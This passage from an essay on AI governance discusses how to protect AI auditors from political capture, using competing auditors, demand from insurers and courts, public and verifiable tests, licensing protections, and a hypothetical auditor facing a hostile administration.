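Whoever controls the list of eligible auditors can still influence the results. Gujarat adopted the new system statewide in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulators can choose, but the board still decides who qualifies. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to a court order requiring audits and to broad agreement among industry, auditors and officials that the old system wasn't working. Such agreement is unlikely in a partisan fight, where one side usually thinks the existing system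 works well, or at least works in its favor.

### Several competing auditors

A government can shut down a market's only auditor with one decision. If there are five, with different funders and methods, an attack on one leaves the other four in place, and a developer can't easily dismiss a finding that several of them share.

Developers may choose the most lenient auditor. In Gujarat, heavy competition among auditors pushed prices below the cost of doing an audit. Reputation helps a little, since Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even there. They also note that audit firms in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

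One remedy is to let the developer choose one auditor and to choose a second by lottery. Both would run the most important tests and publish their results, and a third auditor would step in if the results differed by more than chance could explain. A lenient auditor would then risk embarrassment every time. For politically disputed questions, the law could require agreement between auditors that usually disagree, as Community Notes does with its raters. The second auditor would nearly double the cost of the most important tests, and the agreement rule would let either side block an accurate finding.

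Competition also fails against an order that covers the whole market. Advertisers could have bought ratings from NewsGuard's competitors, but the FTC's orders discouraged the biggest agencies from using any such ratings. And if each party comes to trust only its own auditors, having five auditors may lead to more disputes.

### Insurers, buyers and courts

An auditor is safer from partisan attack if many people want its reports for their own reasons. Fire insurers helped finance the organization that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. They needed to know which products were safe, regardless of who was president.

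Insurers might play the same role for AI, but they learn from claims, and large AI disasters have been too rare for them to learn much. They also care little about losses above their coverage limits. If a developer has $500 million of coverage, its insurer pays the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $50 billion. Insurers may therefore focus more on ordinary errors and discrimination suits than on pandemics, unless the law requires much more coverage than companies would buy voluntarily.

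Courts also create demand for audits. California's SB 813 makes certain audits relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so a careful developer has a reason to get one even if no official asks. But a state agency identifies the standards those audits must follow, and a new agency head could remove some of them. Ordinary rules of evidence, which let a judge consider any competent expert's work, depend less on election results.

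Relying on buyers and insurers is cheap for the government but leaves gaps, because a developer that needs neither can skip the audit. Officials can also pressure the buyers and insurers. The National Rifle Association says New York's financial regulator did this to its insurers, and every insurer in the United States answers to a state regulator. Spreading demand for audits across many states and industries offers some protection, but it works badly if a few companies do most of the buying.

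### Tests that opponents can rerun

An auditor can also publish its test questions, code and scoring rules so that people who suspect bias can run the test themselves. Public testing worked in 2020 with Twitter's automatic image cropping. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that users noticed the software favored white faces over Black faces and women over men, and that Twitter later confirmed it. Anyone with an account and two photographs could run the test, so nobody had to trust a particular auditor.

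Tests on dangerous subjects are harder to publish. A full set of questions about making a virus more contagious could help a terrorist, and developers could train their models on any published test. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Under President Trump's June order, companies can show the government unreleased models subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections, as ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

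A few measures could provide some of the benefits of publication without these risks:

- The auditor could publish the procedure, the scoring rules and a few harmless sample questions, but keep the rest secret.
- Before testing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the full test. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that would change if anyone altered a single word. It reveals nothing about the questions but later proves that the auditor didn't rewrite them after seeing the results.
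- Each party's leaders in the legislature could name two scientists with security clearances to inspect the full test and repeat part of it.
- The auditor could keep complete records for later review. SB 813 requires designated auditors to keep the unredacted versions of their annual reports for five years, and a similar rule could cover the audits themselves.

An auditor can't publish anything its contract lets the developer suppress. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would protect confidential information but otherwise leave evaluators generally free to publish, including about the developer's conduct during the review.

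Rerunning a test does not settle what the result means. Two people can find the same impact ratio of 0.7 and disagree about whether it shows discrimination. Critics can also run a dozen variations of the test and publicize the one that makes the auditor look worst. The auditor can show how unusual that variation is, but this takes time and most people won't read the explanation.

### Protection against removal and retaliation

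The most direct protection is a law that limits why and how officials can remove an auditor. It could give licenses a fixed term, such as six years, and list specific grounds for revocation, such as fraud, hidden conflicts of interest or repeated failures on rechecks. The list would not include a catch-all like SB 813's clause on objectivity. Officials would have to give written reasons and hold a hearing, and the auditor could keep working until a court had ruled.

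Federal law already provides some of this protection. It generally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before revoking a license. ACICS, an accreditor of for-profit colleges, won a new review in 2018 because the Education Department had failed to consider some of its evidence. ACICS didn't deserve to win in the end, but the same requirement to consider evidence would also protect a good accreditor.

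These protections work better for private auditors than for federal officials. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on independent agencies makes it doubtful that Congress can stop a president from firing the director of CAISSI. The decision doesn't prevent Congress from limiting what that director may do to a licensed auditor.

Officials can also retaliate by investigating auditors or threatening their customers. A statute could let auditors sue quickly, recover their legal fees if they win, and keep their customers' names confidential unless a judge agrees that the government needs them. It could also require an official who had publicly attacked an auditor's findings to prove that a later investigation had a different motive. But some officials would then hesitate to investigate a corrupt auditor, or would avoid criticizing it in public.

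NewsGuard's experience suggests that even a strong statute would not stop nervous customers from leaving. A statute also would not stop an administration from waiting for the license to expire, cutting the budget or changing the criteria for everyone.

### When an auditor deserves to lose its authority

These protections would also shield assurance bodies that do their job badly. If ACICS had held a six-year license that only a court could end, it might have kept approving terrible colleges even longer than it did. Credit rating agencies would have welcomed a law against retaliation in 2009, after their ratings had failed in the financial crisis. Politicians are sometimes the first to point out that an expert body is failing, and voters are entitled to elect politicians who will do something about it.

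A partial answer is to bar officials from removing an auditor because they dislike its findings, but to revoke its license automatically if it fails too many rechecks, whoever is in power. Anyone, including a political opponent, could request a recheck by pointing to a specific error. Such a rule would have caught many of Gujarat's old auditors within a year. It would also let a good auditor defend itself with a record of passed rechecks, which is better evidence than a promise of independence.

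But this works only for things that someone can measure again. It can't show whether an auditor should test for racial bias, or how much biological risk is acceptable. Elected officials should be able to change those decisions, and designers of AI assurance should not try to prevent them from doing so. An auditor's supporters aren't entitled to keep its threshold after losing the argument over it, even if they sincerely believe it is the only reasonable one.

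Requiring a year of hearings before an auditor can lose its license protects good auditors from vindictive officials, but it unavoidably gives bad auditors another year to do harm. One compromise is to let the accused auditor keep its license during the case while a second auditor repeats its most important work. Someone would also have to check the second auditor, since capturing it would be the easiest way to get rid of an honest auditor.

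### One auditor and a hostile government

Imagine that Congress has passed a law with most of these features, and that it licenses a nonprofit auditor called Ridgeway to run two tests. For the biological-risk test, Ridgeway recruits 400 volunteers with no laboratory training. Half use an AI model and half use only a search engine, and all attempt a harmless exercise that resembles the hard parts of making a weapon. In the latest audit, 30% of the AI group and 18% of the search-engine group succeeded. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20. The law requires extra safeguards when the estimated difference is above 10 points, so the developer must add them.

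Ridgeway's fairness test gives a hiring tool pairs of résumés that are identical except for the names. The tool prefers the applicant with the white-sounding name 58% of the time, whereas an even-handed tool would be close to 50%. Congress couldn't agree on a threshold, so Ridgeway only reports the figure, and buyers and states decide what to do about it.

A new president then takes office after promising to get rid of "woke auditors". The first attack is on Ridgeway's reputation. The fairness test is public, so a hostile think tank runs it and gets 57%. The think tank still calls the test pointless, but it stops accusing Ridgeway of making up the numbers. Outsiders can't run the biological test, but two scientists chosen by the president's party have inspected it and repeated part of it, and they tell a congressional committee that the test is sound.

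The president then replaces the director of the licensing agency, as the law allows. The new director announces that federal agencies will ignore the fairness results when they buy software. Ridgeway's supporters hate this, but nothing improper has happened. The president campaigned on changing what the government considers, and the new policy does that without altering anyone's findings.

The director then tries to revoke both of Ridgeway's licenses, arguing that an organization willing to run the fairness test can't be objective about anything. The law treats the two licenses separately and doesn't list this as a ground for revocation. Ridgeway keeps working during the case, and recent rechecks support its biological results. It wins after 14 months and $4 million in legal fees, and recovers some of the fees.

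Cutting the budget is a more effective attack. The agency, which approves the fee that funds the biological test, cuts that fee so far that Ridgeway can afford only 100 volunteers. In the test of the next model, the success rates are the same as before, 30% with the model and 18% without it, but the confidence interval for the difference now runs from about −5 to 29 percentage points. Ridgeway can no longer rule out that the model gives beginners no help, and the developer asks a court to suspend the safeguards. The budget cut makes this challenge possible without anyone changing the threshold, the method or the findings. Congress could have prevented this by requiring in law a minimum number of volunteers and a fee large enough to pay for them.

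The director also adds four inexperienced auditors to the four already in the lottery, which cuts Ridgeway's chance of drawing any particular developer from one in four to one in eight. The lottery is still random, and rechecks will expose the new auditors if they are careless, but that could take a couple of years.

Meanwhile, companies that sell to the government stop buying Ridgeway's fairness test, and the number of clients for the test falls from 40 to 25. Most of the remaining clients operate in states that require such a test or have insurers that worry about discrimination suits.

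The director then informally offers to restore the money for the biological test if Ridgeway drops the fairness test. Ridgeway's managers might reasonably think that preventing a pandemic matters more than measuring bias in hiring software. But if they accept, the next administration will know that threatening one test is a good way to change the other. Ridgeway would have been in a stronger position if separate organizations had run the two tests from the beginning, although a small organization that ran only the fairness test might not have survived the loss of 15 clients.

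A president from the other party could use the same methods for different ends. That president might say developers had too much influence over the biological test and want Ridgeway to fail every hiring tool with an impact ratio below four-fifths. Under this law, the president could get that threshold by persuading Congress to adopt it, but not by threatening Ridgeway's license.
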